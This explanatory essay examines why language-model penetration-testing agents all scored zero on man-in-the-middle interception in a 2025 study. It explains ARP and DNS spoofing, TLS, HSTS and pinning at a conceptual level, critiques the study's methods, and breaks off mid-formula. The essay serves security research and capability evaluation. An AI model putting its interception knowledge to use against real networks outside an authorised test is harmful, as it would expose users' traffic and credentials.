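# Why language-model agents have failed at man-in-the-middle network attacks

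## What a man-in-the-middle attack is, and how a language-model agent works on a network

In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone secretly relays, and possibly alters, the traffic between two parties who believe they are talking directly. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) tested six systems built on large language models and found that none ever succeeded at one. The paper blames what such systems can see of a network, what they can do on it and how slowly they react. That explanation is open to dispute, partly because the same paper reports that adding monitoring software fixed the failure.

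The language-model agents were used in a penetration test, an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. In each agent, a language model works in a loop, receiving text about its surroundings, choosing an action and receiving the result.

Man-in-the-middle attacks, also called interception, are far older than language models. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) sets out the assumptions that internet engineers usually work from. They assume that the two computers at the ends have not been compromised, but that the attacker effectively controls everything between them. The attacker can read, remove or change any packet (one of the small blocks into which computers split what they send), or insert a forged one. A man in the middle uses these powers to pose as each party to the other. The document treats this as different in kind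 from other tampering because it targets the identity of the parties rather than the stream of data. Checking that a message arrived exactly as its sender wrote it gives little protection if the sender is the attacker.

### How a message finds its destination

A computer on an office or home network has an internet address, which can change from day to day, and a 48-bit hardware address, which the maker normally builds into the network card. Programs use the internet address, but delivering data over the local cable or Wi-Fi requires the hardware address. The Address Resolution Protocol (ARP) finds the hardware address that matches a given internet address.

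*An Ethernet Address Resolution Protocol* (Plummer, 1982) specifies how a computer finds the hardware address that goes with an internet address. The computer first looks in a table of known pairings. If the destination is missing, it broadcasts a request for the hardware address to every machine on the local network. The request also contains the sender's own pair of addresses. The machine with the requested internet address replies directly. Neither message includes proof that its pairing is true, but the two machines store each other's pairings, and any other machine that already has an entry for the sender replaces it with the new one.

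Plummer's memo never mentions an attacker. Plummer was concerned about wasted traffic. If 100 workstations each announced their addresses every ten minutes, the network would carry one such packet every six seconds, and most machines would have no use for it. He considered bad information only from faulty hardware or software, or from an address that had passed to different equipment. He reasoned that errors could not spread from machine to machine and last forever, because each machine sends pairings only for itself. That holds as long as no machine deliberately sends false pairings. Plummer wrote that clearing out stale entries "clearly needs more thought if it is believed to be important".

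In ARP spoofing, an attacker sends a forged message that links another machine's internet address to the attacker's own hardware address. Packets meant for that machine then go to the attacker. This works only within the local network because ARP messages don't travel beyond it.

The Domain Name System (DNS) does a similar job one step earlier and on a much larger scale. When a person or program refers to a website by name, the computer asks a DNS server for the internet address it needs to reach the site. According to *Threat Analysis of the Domain Name System (DNS)* (Atkins and Austein, 2004), each query or answer usually travels in a single unsigned, unencrypted packet. Someone who can see the query can therefore send a false answer, and the computer will probably accept it if it arrives before the real one. DNS spoofing gives the victim's computer a false address for a name, so the computer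 sends its traffic to the wrong machine, which may be anywhere in the world.

Atkins and Austein give two reasons why DNS messages were not individually signed. First, protecting every exchange separately would take extra processing for each message and require a trust relationship between all the parties that might help to answer a query. They judged that this would almost certainly be too great a burden for the busiest servers, at the root of the naming system. Second, a lookup can pass through several servers, and a secure link between each pair of them does not show that the answer is the one the owner of the name published. DNSSEC later addressed this by having the owner sign the data itself. Work on DNSSEC began in 1993, and Atkins and Austein admit with some embarrassment that theirs was the first attempt by the internet's standards body to write down the threats it was supposed to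 counter.

This explains why authentication was hard to add, but the evidence for why the first designers left it out is mostly recollection. According to SC Magazine's *Turning 30 world wide web SC and security grow up together*, early cryptography came in separate, expensive boxes, and Vint Cerf, one of the internet's original designers, has said that building it in might have made the network too difficult for people to adopt. That may well be true of the internet as a whole. For ARP, the simpler reading of Plummer's memo is that he did not consider the possibility of a hostile machine on the office cable.

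Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts web connections and checks the server's identity. The current standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), requires these protections to hold even against an attacker with complete control of the network. The server must always prove its identity. A client, such as a browser, may also do so but usually does not.

A server proves its identity to a browser roughly as follows. The two first agree on shared keys and encrypt everything after that. The server then sends a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. Because anyone can copy a certificate, the server also signs a record of the exchange so far with the matching private key, which only the real owner should hold. The browser checks that signature, then checks that the certificate leads back to a trust anchor,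 a certificate authority the device already trusts. It also checks that the name on the certificate is the one the user asked for. Rescorla and Korver insist on this step because a valid certificate for another site doesn't prove this site's identity. The TLS standard leaves the details of the name check to the software that uses it. If the handshake fails, the connection ends.

To intercept a TLS connection, an attacker has to impersonate the server by getting the browser to accept the attacker's key as the website's. The attacker would then hold two encrypted connections, one with each party, and pass messages between them. Verifying the identity of one party is enough to prevent the attack. Rescorla and Korver compare a one-sided check to a telephone call without caller ID, where the caller can be fairly sure they reached the right number but the person who answers doesn't know who is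 calling.

### Getting into the path, reading, and being accepted

"Interception" covers three separate achievements, and it is possible to manage one without the others.

The attacker first has to get into the path of the traffic. Rescorla and Korver distinguish machines on the path between two parties, which can read, change or drop what passes, from machines elsewhere, which can send packets under a false address but will not necessarily receive the replies. A machine off the path has to change the route first. ARP spoofing does this on a local network, and DNS spoofing does it by changing the destination. Whoever runs the Wi-Fi access point in a café is already in the path of every customer's traffic.

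The next stage is reading the traffic, and what an attacker in the path can read depends on encryption. Telnet, an old protocol for logging in to a distant computer, sends passwords as plain text, so the attacker can read them. If the connection uses TLS, the attacker gets packets full of ciphertext. An attacker can also read traffic without being in the path, because a wireless signal reaches everyone in range, and on older wired networks each machine could see all of its neighbours' traffic. This is eavesdropping without impersonation, which Rescorla and Korver call a passive attack because the attacker writes nothing to the network.

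The last stage is being accepted as the genuine party. On an unprotected connection this takes almost no work, because neither side checks. On a TLS connection it is the hard part, and it has to happen before the attacker can read any traffic, so the order of the stages is not fixed. An agent can therefore score zero on interception for quite different reasons. It may never get into the path, or it may get there and find that the browser refuses its certificate. The second failure may have little to do with language models, since a human attacker would have met the same refusal.

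### The loop, and the software around the model

A language model takes in text and produces text. It has no network connection of its own, so something has to pass information and commands between it and the machines. In the penetration tests that *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) describes, the researchers did this themselves. They gave the model information about the target, carried out the commands and mouse clicks it suggested, and summarized the results for it.

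More often, a program called the harness runs the model's actions and controls what the model is shown. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness combines instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls before the model produces an answer for the user.

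Codex programs computers rather than attacking them, and it is newer than the agents in the 2025 test, but it works in the same loop. In the loop Huang and colleagues describe, a model generates the next action, a tool or terminal carries it out, and the model analyses the feedback before choosing again.

In Codex, as Bolin describes it, each request to the model is self-contained, so the harness has to send the history every time. The model receives no input between calls, so anything that happens on the network in the interval can affect its next choice only if some trace of it ends up in the prompt. The model can also take in only so much text at once, and when the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. The harness therefore affects what information the model has both when it passes on a command's output and when it condenses the history.

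### A printer that does not answer

An invented and harmless case shows what this means in practice. Someone in an office asks an agent why the printer cannot be reached. A few minutes earlier a technician fitted the printer with a new network card. The printer has kept its internet address but has a new hardware address, and the agent's computer still has the old pairing in its ARP table. (Plummer's memo discusses stale entries of just this sort.)

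On the first turn (one pass round the loop), the model outputs a request to check whether the printer responds. The harness runs the check and adds the result, "no reply", to the prompt. On the second turn, the model requests the computer's address table, and the harness adds that too. One of the table's few rows pairs the printer's internet address with the hardware address of a card the technician has removed. The model then starts its next response, which takes perhaps five seconds to generate.

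During those five seconds, the printer finishes starting up. To find the office router, it broadcasts an ARP request containing its own IP and hardware addresses to every machine in the office. The agent's computer already has an entry for the printer, so it follows Plummer's rule and replaces the old hardware address with the new one within a few milliseconds. The computer can now reach the printer, but the agent's prompt still contains the old entry.

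On the third turn, the model's output reasonably suggests that the row may be out of date and includes a request for the harness to delete it and test again. The printer responds, and the agent reports to the user that it fixed the problem by clearing a stale entry. The agent was right about the cause, but deleting the row fixed nothing because the fault had cleared before the agent acted. The text the agent had read contained no evidence of this.

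The printed table is a textual abstraction, a written summary of network state that the model receives instead of the live traffic. It was accurate when the command ran, but it did not record when the pairing arrived or which message brought it, and it could not change afterwards.

The agent lacked low-level agency, the ability to observe and act on packets and connections directly. It could only request commands and wait for their text output. With low-level agency, it could have detected the printer's broadcast as it arrived, or sent the printer an ARP request directly and examined the reply.

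Delay is a separate problem, although all three act together in the example. If the model had responded within a millisecond, the table would still have been current, but it would not have shown the broadcast. A complete log of ARP messages would have included the broadcast, but the model would have read about it several seconds late.

How much a text-only view of the network hides depends on the harness at least as much as on the model. A harness can run a program that records every address message on the office network and pass that record to the model as text, including the event that mattered. The 2025 test used a setup closer to the printer agent's. Huang and colleagues list among the test's limitations that they relied on parsing the text of commands and did not connect their agents directly to tools for monitoring a network or analysing live traffic.

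## What address tables, encrypted DNS and certificate checks prevent

Whether an agent can intercept traffic depends on the defences of the machines under attack as well as on its view of the network. Huang and colleagues report that several of these defences stopped their agents. Engineers designed them with human attackers and ordinary software in mind. Most have a published standard that specifies what the defence checks and what it leaves to others.

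### Fixed address tables

A static ARP table is a fixed list of address pairings that an administrator enters on a computer. The computer ignores any information in ARP messages about the listed addresses, whether true or false. To redirect the computer's traffic with ARP, an interceptor would need administrator rights on that computer, which being on the same office network does not provide.

A forged message doesn't change a static table, so the user sees nothing when one arrives. People are more likely to notice the table when it is wrong. In the printer example, a static table on the agent's computer would have kept the old network card's address, and the printer would have stayed unreachable until somebody edited the table.

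Static tables are an operating-system feature with no standard of their own, but their limits follow from how they work. A table protects only the address pairings it lists, and only on the machine that holds it, so an administrator has to set entries at both ends of a connection. It doesn't encrypt traffic, and it can't stop a machine already in the path, such as a café's access point, from intercepting it.

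The upkeep of static tables grows quickly with the number of machines. If each of *n* machines holds a fixed entry for every other, there are *n*(*n* − 1) entries to maintain, which is 90 for ten machines and 249,500 for five hundred. Fixing only the pairings between each machine and the router reduces the total for five hundred machines to a thousand, but someone still has to edit the tables for every new laptop or replaced network card. Static tables therefore suit networks that rarely change, such as a rack of servers or factory control equipment.

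Larger networks usually run the check in their switches, the devices that connect machines by cable. In dynamic ARP inspection, a switch records which internet address the network has assigned to each machine and drops ARP messages that contradict that record. Many public Wi-Fi networks instead use client isolation, in which the access point blocks all direct traffic between customers' devices.

### Encrypted lookups

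DNS-over-HTTPS looks up a site's address over an encrypted and authenticated web connection. According to Hoffman and McManus (2018) in *DNS Queries over HTTPS (DoH)*, one of its two main purposes is to prevent devices on the network path from interfering with lookups.

The computer checks the DNS server's certificate much as a browser checks a website's. It accepts answers only from servers in its own settings and must ignore answers it did not request, even if they look valid. An interceptor without the DNS server's private key cannot produce an answer that the computer will accept, even if the forged answer arrives first. The interceptor can still block the connection, in which case a browser set to use only encrypted lookups shows an error page.

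The DNS server usually has a name too, and a computer cannot ask a server for that server's own address. Hoffman and McManus suggest putting the address in the computer's settings or using ordinary DNS for that one lookup. If ordinary DNS returns a false address, the connection fails because the computer still checks the server's certificate.

DNS-over-HTTPS protects the conversation with the DNS server, but Hoffman and McManus state that the server can still return invalid data. They add that DNSSEC, in which the owner of a name signs the records, solves a different problem and remains just as necessary. In *Top 1 Million Analysis*, Helme (2026) crawled a list of the million most popular sites and found DNSSEC on only 73,405 of the 819,002 that responded, about 9%. For the rest, users have to trust whoever runs their DNS server. Encryption still leaves the size and timing of messages visible,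 which can reveal something about their content. It also disables network administrators' filters that rely on reading unencrypted lookups.

Around 2021, almost all DNS lookups were still unencrypted, although browsers, phones and large DNS providers had begun to change that. Adoption of encrypted DNS since then is hard to measure from outside. Surveys of websites, such as Helme's, cannot show it, because whether a lookup is encrypted depends on the visitor's device.

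### The authorities a browser accepts

Both encrypted lookups and encrypted web pages depend on the device's trust anchors. Anyone can make a certificate with a bank's name on it, but an interceptor lacks the signature of an accepted authority, which is supposed to sign only for people who have shown that they control the name.

When this check fails, the browser shows a warning but often lets the user continue. Hodges, Jackson and Barth (2012), in *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)*, explain that browsers offered this choice so that people could still use sites whose owners had set up encryption incorrectly. A user can rarely tell such a mistake from an attack, because both produce much the same warning.

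The makers of browsers and operating systems decide which certificate authorities to accept, and they revise those decisions. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Google announced on December 3 that Chrome will stop trusting authorities' P-256 keys, a common type, on March 15, 2027. The change is part of a faster move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Visitors to a site whose certificate still depends on such a key will see a full-page warning, even if the site is genuine and nobody is intercepting the connection.

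A more serious limit is that any accepted authority can generally sign a certificate for any site. A careless or compromised authority may sign one for a bank that has never been its customer, and the browser's check will succeed.

Encryption is now close to universal. According to the Web Almanac's *Security* chapter for 2025, part of a yearly survey of the web, 98.8% of requests on mobile connections used it, as did 97.3% of home pages. Helme's crawler found that 658,038 sites redirected visitors to an encrypted connection in June 2026, up from 62,043 in 2015, but that was only about 80% of the sites that responded. The gap between the two sources probably comes from their methods. Helme's crawler makes an unencrypted request and records whether the site redirects it, so it doesn't count sites that offer encryption without requiring it. The main browsers now try an encrypted connection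 first, which the Web Almanac gives as part of the reason for its high numbers.

### HSTS and the first request

HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) lets a site require browsers to use encrypted connections. When someone typed a bank's address without "https", browsers traditionally sent the first request unencrypted and waited for the bank to redirect them. Hodges and colleagues note that one such request can expose a session cookie, the data that keeps a user logged in. They mention Firesheep, a browser extension that let people collect the session cookies of others on the same network.

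A site that uses HSTS sends the browser an instruction with a time limit, often a year. Until the limit expires, the browser changes every unencrypted address for that site to an encrypted one before it sends anything. It also ends the connection if there is any certificate error, however minor, and shows an error page with no button to continue. Hodges and colleagues wanted this to resemble a server failure, where the user can only wait and try again. They call letting users continue past the error "a recipe for a man-in-the-middle attack".

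An interceptor would therefore need a valid certificate for the site, because the user can no longer accept an invalid one. The browser also ignores the instruction unless it arrives over an encrypted connection without errors. Otherwise, a man in the middle could cancel the instruction or impose it on a site that has no encryption, making that site unreachable.

Hodges and colleagues state that HSTS does not prevent phishing, in which the fake site has a different address from the real one, and cannot help if malicious software is already running on the user's computer. It also does not protect a browser's first visit to a site, because the browser has not yet received the site's instruction to use encryption. Browser makers can protect these first visits by shipping a list of sites that require encryption.

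Many sites use HSTS, but often not in its strictest form. The Web Almanac found it on 36% of mobile pages in 2025, up six percentage points in a year, and Helme counted 252,846 sites using it in June 2026, about 31% of those that responded. Only 53,019 of them met the conditions for the preloaded list, which are a time limit of at least a year, coverage of all subdomains and a request for preloading. Some sites may have good reason to hold back. Hodges and colleagues warn that any subdomain without working encryption becomes unreachable once HSTS covers it. Their example is a certificate authority that publishes its lists of cancelled certificates on an unencrypted subdomain. If it applies HSTS to all its subdomains, browsers can no longer fetch those lists.

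Chrome has since narrowed the first-visit gap for sites that never adopted HSTS. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, announced that from Chrome 154, due in October 2026, the browser would ask permission before its first unencrypted connection to any public site. On October 21, 2026, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, reported that the setting was on by default for all users. They explain that the old "Not Secure" label in the address bar was too weak because people overlooked it, a redirect could finish before the browser had time to show it and, most importantly, it appeared only after the data had been sent.

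The new warning is weaker than HSTS because the user can accept the risk. Chrome does not repeat it for sites the user has approved, according to *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* (Oberoi, 2026). The plan initially exempted local addresses and internal networks, according to PPC Land's *Chrome enforces secure connections by default in October 2026*. Most people will seldom see the warning because 95 to 99% of page visits in Chrome are encrypted, a level already reached in 2020, according to Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April*.

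### Pinning, and why browsers gave it up

Certificate pinning is meant to protect against a careless or compromised certificate authority. An app that uses pinning accepts only particular certificates or keys for a server, even if an authority it trusts has signed others. *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP* (Evans, Palmer and Sleevi, 2015) specifies a version for websites and browsers.

In this version, a site sends the browser a list of fingerprints, which are short codes computed from public keys. On later visits the browser carries out the usual certificate checks, then computes a fingerprint for every key in the chain that runs from the site's certificate up to the trust anchor. If *C* is the set of fingerprints from the chain and *P* is the set the browser has stored, the browser continues only if

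*C* ∩ *P* ≠ ∅

At least one key in the chain has to be on the list. A bank might pin its own key, or the keys of the two authorities it uses. A certificate from any other authority would then fail, and the user could not override the error. Evans and colleagues admit that this is imperfect. The browser has no pins on its first visit, and the standard lets it skip the check when the certificate comes from an authority the user has added to the device.

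If a site pinned only its own key and then lost it, returning visitors would be unable to connect until the pins expired. Evans and colleagues therefore required each site to pin an unused spare key as well, and suggested that browsers discard pins after about 60 days. A site could instead pin an authority's key, which gives it more freedom to change its own keys but leaves more people able to vouch for it.

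Two and a half years later, *Intent To Deprecate And Remove* (Palmer, 2017), written by one of the three, proposed removing the feature from Chrome. Hardly anyone used it. In August 2016, Helme had found it on 375 of the million most popular sites. Palmer thought this was because site owners could not choose pins reliably, since they don't control which authorities their visitors' devices accept or how those authorities organize their keys. A mistake could make a site unusable. Someone with a wrongly issued certificate could also lock visitors out of the real site, even if it had never used pinning. Palmer called this "hostile pinning" but knew of no case of it.

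Palmer recommended certificate transparency instead, under which authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs so that a site's owner can spot one they didn't request. In the discussion that followed, one person objected that a log reveals an attack only after it has happened, whereas a pin prevents it. Another doubted that anybody would watch the logs for a small site, and thought two years was far too short a trial. These objections are fair, but they don't address the risk of lock-out. Phillip Hallam-Baker, who regretted the failure, said that most sites worry much more about going offline than about losing confidentiality, and that using the feature took "a world class crypto group" or a great deal of misplaced confidence.

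Chrome removed support for web pinning in January 2019, and Firefox did the same a year later. In June 2026, Helme still found the pinning instruction on 654 sites, more than in 2016, although it no longer does anything.

Pinning probably survived in apps because the company behind a banking app, for example, generally runs the server as well. It knows which keys the server will use and can deliver new pins in an update. Chrome's history fits this explanation. In 2017 it also had a built-in list of pins for a few organizations, including Google, Facebook and Dropbox, and Palmer proposed keeping that list longer than the version open to every site.

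Pinning still takes a lot of work to maintain. The company has to plan each key change in advance, put the new pin in an update and wait for people to install it, or older copies of the app will refuse to connect to the company's server. Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates for just over half of all sites, now signs with several different keys to discourage people from pinning them, according to the Web Almanac. Chrome's rejection of P-256 keys could create similar work. If a company has pinned an authority's P-256 key in its app and needs a new certificate to keep its website working in Chrome, it will have to update the app before changing the certificate on a server that the app and website share.

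Website surveys can't measure how many apps use pinning, because the pins are inside the apps. An app's pinning also may not work. *Okara* (2026), a study of Android apps, found improper or bypassable pinning in some popular apps as well as in obscure ones.

### A laptop in a café

Someone sits down in a café, connects a laptop to the Wi-Fi and types the name of their bank.

The laptop has already used ARP to find the router. It has no static ARP table, which would be impractical because it often joins unfamiliar networks. Suppose an attacker sitting nearby is now relaying everything the laptop sends.

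The customer typed only the bank's name, but the bank is on the browser's preloaded HSTS list. The browser changes the address to HTTPS before sending anything, so the interceptor has no unencrypted request to read or answer.

The browser now needs the bank's internet address and looks it up with DNS-over-HTTPS. The lookup is encrypted when it passes through the interceptor's machine. Any change to it would break the connection, so the browser receives either the DNS server's own answer or none. If the laptop had used ordinary DNS, a forged answer might have sent the browser to the wrong machine, and only the certificate check would have protected the customer.

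The browser next checks that the machine at the other end has a valid certificate for the bank's name. An interceptor posing as the bank could present a copy of the bank's real certificate, but it is useless without the bank's private key. If the interceptor makes a certificate, no accepted authority has signed it, and a genuine certificate for the interceptor's own website has the wrong name on it. In each case, the browser ends the connection before sending a password or session cookie. The customer sees an error page, and HSTS removes the option to continue past it.

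If the interceptor passes the packets along unchanged, every check succeeds because the laptop is talking to the bank, and the customer logs in as usual. The interceptor is in the path but can learn little beyond which machines the laptop contacted, when, and roughly how much data they exchanged.

Later the customer opens the bank's app on a phone. If the app pins properly, it also checks that the server's certificate matches the certificate or key it expects from the bank. It would therefore refuse a certificate that an accepted authority had wrongly issued in the bank's name, most likely with a vague message about being unable to connect.

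### The same answer for every attacker

When a browser connects to a bank, it computes whether the certificate and signature it receives are valid, and the result is the same whether they came from a person, a script or a language-model agent. Reacting faster would not help an attacker, because the browser rejects an invalid signature whenever it arrives. Seeing every packet live would not help either, because the bank's private key never crosses the network. The causes that Huang and colleagues propose for their agents' failures are therefore irrelevant here. A skilled human would also fail against a properly working certificate check, so an agent's failure against one is very little evidence about language models.

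The argument is weaker where a protection leaves the decision to a person. A warning that the user can dismiss works only if the user heeds it. Phishing depends on how convincing the fake is, so the attacker's skill matters, and a language model might well do better than a script.

On a network with no static address tables, switch inspection or client isolation, ARP itself does not prevent a forged pairing of IP and MAC addresses, and ordinary software has long been able to exploit this. If an agent cannot get into the traffic path on such a network, the fault may lie with the model or its harness. To distinguish these failures from those caused by network protections, an experiment needs a human or a script to attempt the same interception on the same network, with the same protections switched on.

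## The 2025 experiment in which every agent failed

Huang and colleagues report no such comparison. They studied how far language-model agents could get through a whole penetration test, and interception was one of seven kinds of task. Most of their paper concerns memory and planning. It covers interception in a few paragraphs and omits some details needed to interpret the result. They posted the paper in September 2025 and presented it that November at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing.

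### Six systems, three models

Three of the systems were single chat models: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other three divide the work among modules, each of which gives a language model its own instructions. PentestGPT has separate modules for planning, writing commands and condensing their output. AutoAttacker has a similar structure and also stores past experience. PenHeal first looks for weaknesses and then recommends repairs, with an extra component that supplies reference material.

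All three modular systems ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and so did one of the other three agents. Because four of the six shared a model, the failure of all six is weaker evidence about language models in general than it would be if each had run on a different model. Huang and colleagues used the public code for PentestGPT but rebuilt AutoAttacker and PenHeal from published descriptions, so those two may not perform like the originals.

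Every model ran at a temperature of 0.8. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At 0.8, an agent may fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next, so the number of attempts matters.

It is unclear how much the agents did on their own. In the loop that Huang and colleagues describe, a tool or terminal carries out the model's action. But they also counted user interactions, and GPT-4 had 24 in reconnaissance alone, along with four human interventions. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) tested a system with the original PentestGPT design, in which a person runs each command and returns the output. If the 2025 test used PentestGPT in the same way, the agent's delay in responding to network events included the time a person took to type.

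### Fourteen machines and 204 subtasks

The agents worked on 14 practice machines, which are computers made vulnerable on purpose so that people can learn on them. Most came from Hack The Box, a training site, and the rest from VulnHub, a similar site, and Metasploitable, a well-known practice machine. Huang and colleagues divided each machine into 8 to 22 subtasks, 204 in total. An agent started knowing only its final target, and what it found at each stage determined what it could try next.

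The subtasks fall into seven categories, one of which is interception. Among the other six, reconnaissance means finding out which services a machine runs, and credential attacks try to guess or crack passwords. Exploitation uses a known flaw to get into a machine, and post-exploitation means gaining more rights or reaching other machines afterward. Web exploitation uses flaws in websites. Active Directory attacks target the directory of users and computers that many organizations run on Microsoft software.

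The main measure is the subtask completion rate, the share of the intermediate goals that an agent achieves:

*SCR*(*m*, *j*) = Σ*ᵢ* *C*(*m*, *j*, *i*) ÷ Σ*ᵢ* *T*(*m*, *j*, *i*)

Here *m* is the system, *j* is the subtask and *i* is the attempt. *C* is 1 if the system succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *T* is the total number of subtasks. A system that completes four of seven subtasks scores 57%.

If *T* counts every subtask, as the definition implies, an agent that never attempts a subtask gets the same score as one that attempts it and fails. The paper also defines a "false rate", the share of attempted subtasks that end in failure, which would help distinguish the two cases, but it doesn't report this rate for interception.

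### Zero in one row

Huang and colleagues report these completion rates:

| Category | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 100% | 100% | 63% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Credential attacks | 57% | 57% | 29% | 29% | 71% | 60% |
| Exploitation | 70% | 40% | 23% | 25% | 45% | 80% |
| Post-exploitation | 82% | 55% | 36% | 45% | 64% | 73% |
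| Interception | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Web exploitation | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Active Directory | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The lowest score outside interception is 23%. The six systems average 47% in exploitation, the next hardest category. Interception is the only category in which every system got the same score.

The test does not seem to have been hard overall. In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested plain GPT-4 on other practice machines. The model completed 55 of 77 subtasks on easy machines and 30 of 71 on medium ones, and did worse on hard ones. In the 2025 test, whose machines ranged from easy to hard, GPT-4 averaged 85% across the six categories other than interception.

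Some of those high scores may come from memory. Lovelace and colleagues used three practice machines with the same names as machines in the 2025 test (Metasploitable, Bob and Tr0ll) and warn that all three have public walkthroughs, which the models may have seen in training. They also note that Metasploitable has several independent vulnerable services and no single intended route. An agent can take it over without intercepting anything, so a typical walkthrough would help less with interception than with the other categories. That could widen the gap between interception and the other categories even if the agents reason equally well in all of them.

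The percentages are also based on small numbers. All six post-exploitation scores match a whole number of subtasks completed out of 11, and the web scores are all either 50% or 100%. For interception, the appendix lists only one technique, capturing the username and password from a Telnet login. If that was the whole category, an agent with one attempt could score only 0% or 100%.

The paper's commentary doesn't always match this table. Huang and colleagues write that performance dropped sharply on Active Directory, especially for Gemini and AutoAttacker, but in the table every system except Gemini has 100% there, including AutoAttacker.

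### Three causes, and the failures behind them

Huang and colleagues attribute the zeros to "fundamental limitations of current LLMs" in tasks that require close, real-time interaction with a changing network. They name three causes: the agents rely on textual abstractions of network state, lack low-level agency, and have trouble doing several things at once and responding in under a second.

All three descriptions are accurate, but they may not explain why the agents failed, because much of what they describe is also true of people. A human tester reads text on a screen, types commands and can't respond to a packet within a millisecond. Software handles the packets while the tester decides what to do next.

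The paper supports its explanation with a list of what went wrong, and the items on it are of quite different kinds.

Several of the failures were attempts that a protection blocked. The agents tried ARP spoofing on networks with static ARP tables, and DNS spoofing against a client that used DNS-over-HTTPS. They also tried to intercept TLS connections, but failed because the client had no trust anchor for the interceptor's certificate, or because of HSTS or certificate pinning. These protections would have stopped a human too. The agents' judgement can fairly be criticised, since an expert would have noticed a static table and not tried ARP spoofing, but noticing the table would not have made the attack work.

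In other cases the agents did not check what the client supported. They tried to insert JavaScript into traffic bound for programs that don't run it, such as curl, a command-line tool that fetches web pages, and they tried to push connections down to a weaker form of TLS. Here the agents do look at fault, and a more ordinary explanation than slow reactions or a text-only view is that they acted on a guess. Those two limits don't explain the mistake very well, because the kind of program at the other end doesn't change from one second to the next, and a line of text can record it.

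Huang and colleagues report figures consistent with this, although they do not separate interception from other difficult tasks. Of the failures across these tasks, they attributed half to information buried in long prompts, 30% to the models' tendency to give an answer whatever the circumstances, and 8% to gaps in knowledge. Only 12% came from the lack of any way to check the state of the environment while the agent was running, the cause closest to the three proposed.

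The last item on the list concerns traffic the agents could read but did not understand.

### A password in plain text

The appendix describes only one interception scenario in detail. In it, Metasploitable runs a Telnet service, and the agent has to capture a username and password as somebody logs in. Telnet has no encryption or certificates, so trust anchors, HSTS and pinning do not apply. A static ARP table could still prevent the agent from intercepting the traffic, but the description does not mention one.

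In a footnote, Huang and colleagues report that in simulated versions of this scenario the models consistently failed to identify login prompts, even when the intercepted traffic contained readable credentials. The models treated the login as ordinary traffic. They attribute this to a lack of "session-level reasoning", which presumably means that the models did not connect the packets belonging to one login.

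This is the most informative failure in the paper, and the official explanation fits it badly. In these runs, the traffic had already been captured and contained the password, so the text did not leave out the crucial fact. The agent did not need to send any packets, and a five-second delay in replying would not have mattered because the password was saved. The agent only had to read the traffic, which ought to suit a language model. Deng and colleagues had found that such models were good at using common testing tools and interpreting their output.

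Part of the explanation may still hold. A record of captured traffic can be long and cluttered, and the login may have been a few lines among thousands. If so, the form in which the agents received the traffic contributed to their failure. But a clearer summary of the same text would fix that problem, which would have nothing to do with speed or direct access to packets.

Agents make similar mistakes in environments that don't change. Lovelace and colleagues ran the old PentestGPT design with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and reviewed the three trials in which the agent got stuck. In one, the agent found a file whose name was the password it needed, but mistook the decoy text inside for the password. In another, it reanalysed a saved packet capture as though for the first time. The researchers concluded that each time the agent had evidence for a way forward but did not act on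 it.

Newer agents can overcome such mistakes. A later, autonomous version of PentestGPT running Claude Opus 4.8 completed every subtask on the same two machines in every trial that Lovelace and colleagues counted. They changed the model, the harness and the memory together, so they can't say which made the difference. They also reported no measure of interception.

Metasploitable's Telnet service cannot explain failures involving encrypted lookups, browsers' HSTS lists or pinned certificates. Huang and colleagues must have run other interception tests, or at least had agents attempt other kinds of interception, but they do not describe the networks or client programs involved. Readers therefore cannot tell how many of the zeros were due to the protections and how many to the agents.

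### What the zero rests on

Huang and colleagues also rated how easy each system was to use. For every category, they recorded the number of user interactions, the number of human interventions and a knowledge level from 1 (basic) to 3 (expert). GPT-4 is listed with 24 interactions, 4 interventions and a knowledge level of 2 for reconnaissance, and with 15 interactions, no interventions and a knowledge level of 3 for Active Directory. For interception, all six systems are listed with no interactions, no interventions and a knowledge level of 1.

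The table records no human interactions with any system during the interception tests. That can't be right, because the appendix reproduces a model's reply to a request to intercept Telnet traffic, and the list of failures describes what agents tried. Perhaps the researchers counted interactions only for subtasks that a system completed, or entered zeros because the category had scored zero. The knowledge level is also odd, because it rates the task as basic even though the paper presents it as beyond all the systems. Elsewhere, the paper gives interception as an example of a high-risk task that involved more human intervention, but the table shows none.

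The criteria for success at interception are also missing. The main text refers readers to an appendix for the criteria, which gives them only for the other six categories. For reconnaissance, for example, an agent had to identify the open ports that led to a way in. Readers can't tell whether interception required an agent to get into the path, record the traffic or pick out the password. If the footnote describes typical runs, an agent might have captured the traffic and still scored zero because it did not identify the password.

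Nor does the paper give the number of attempts. If a system succeeds with probability *p* each time and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

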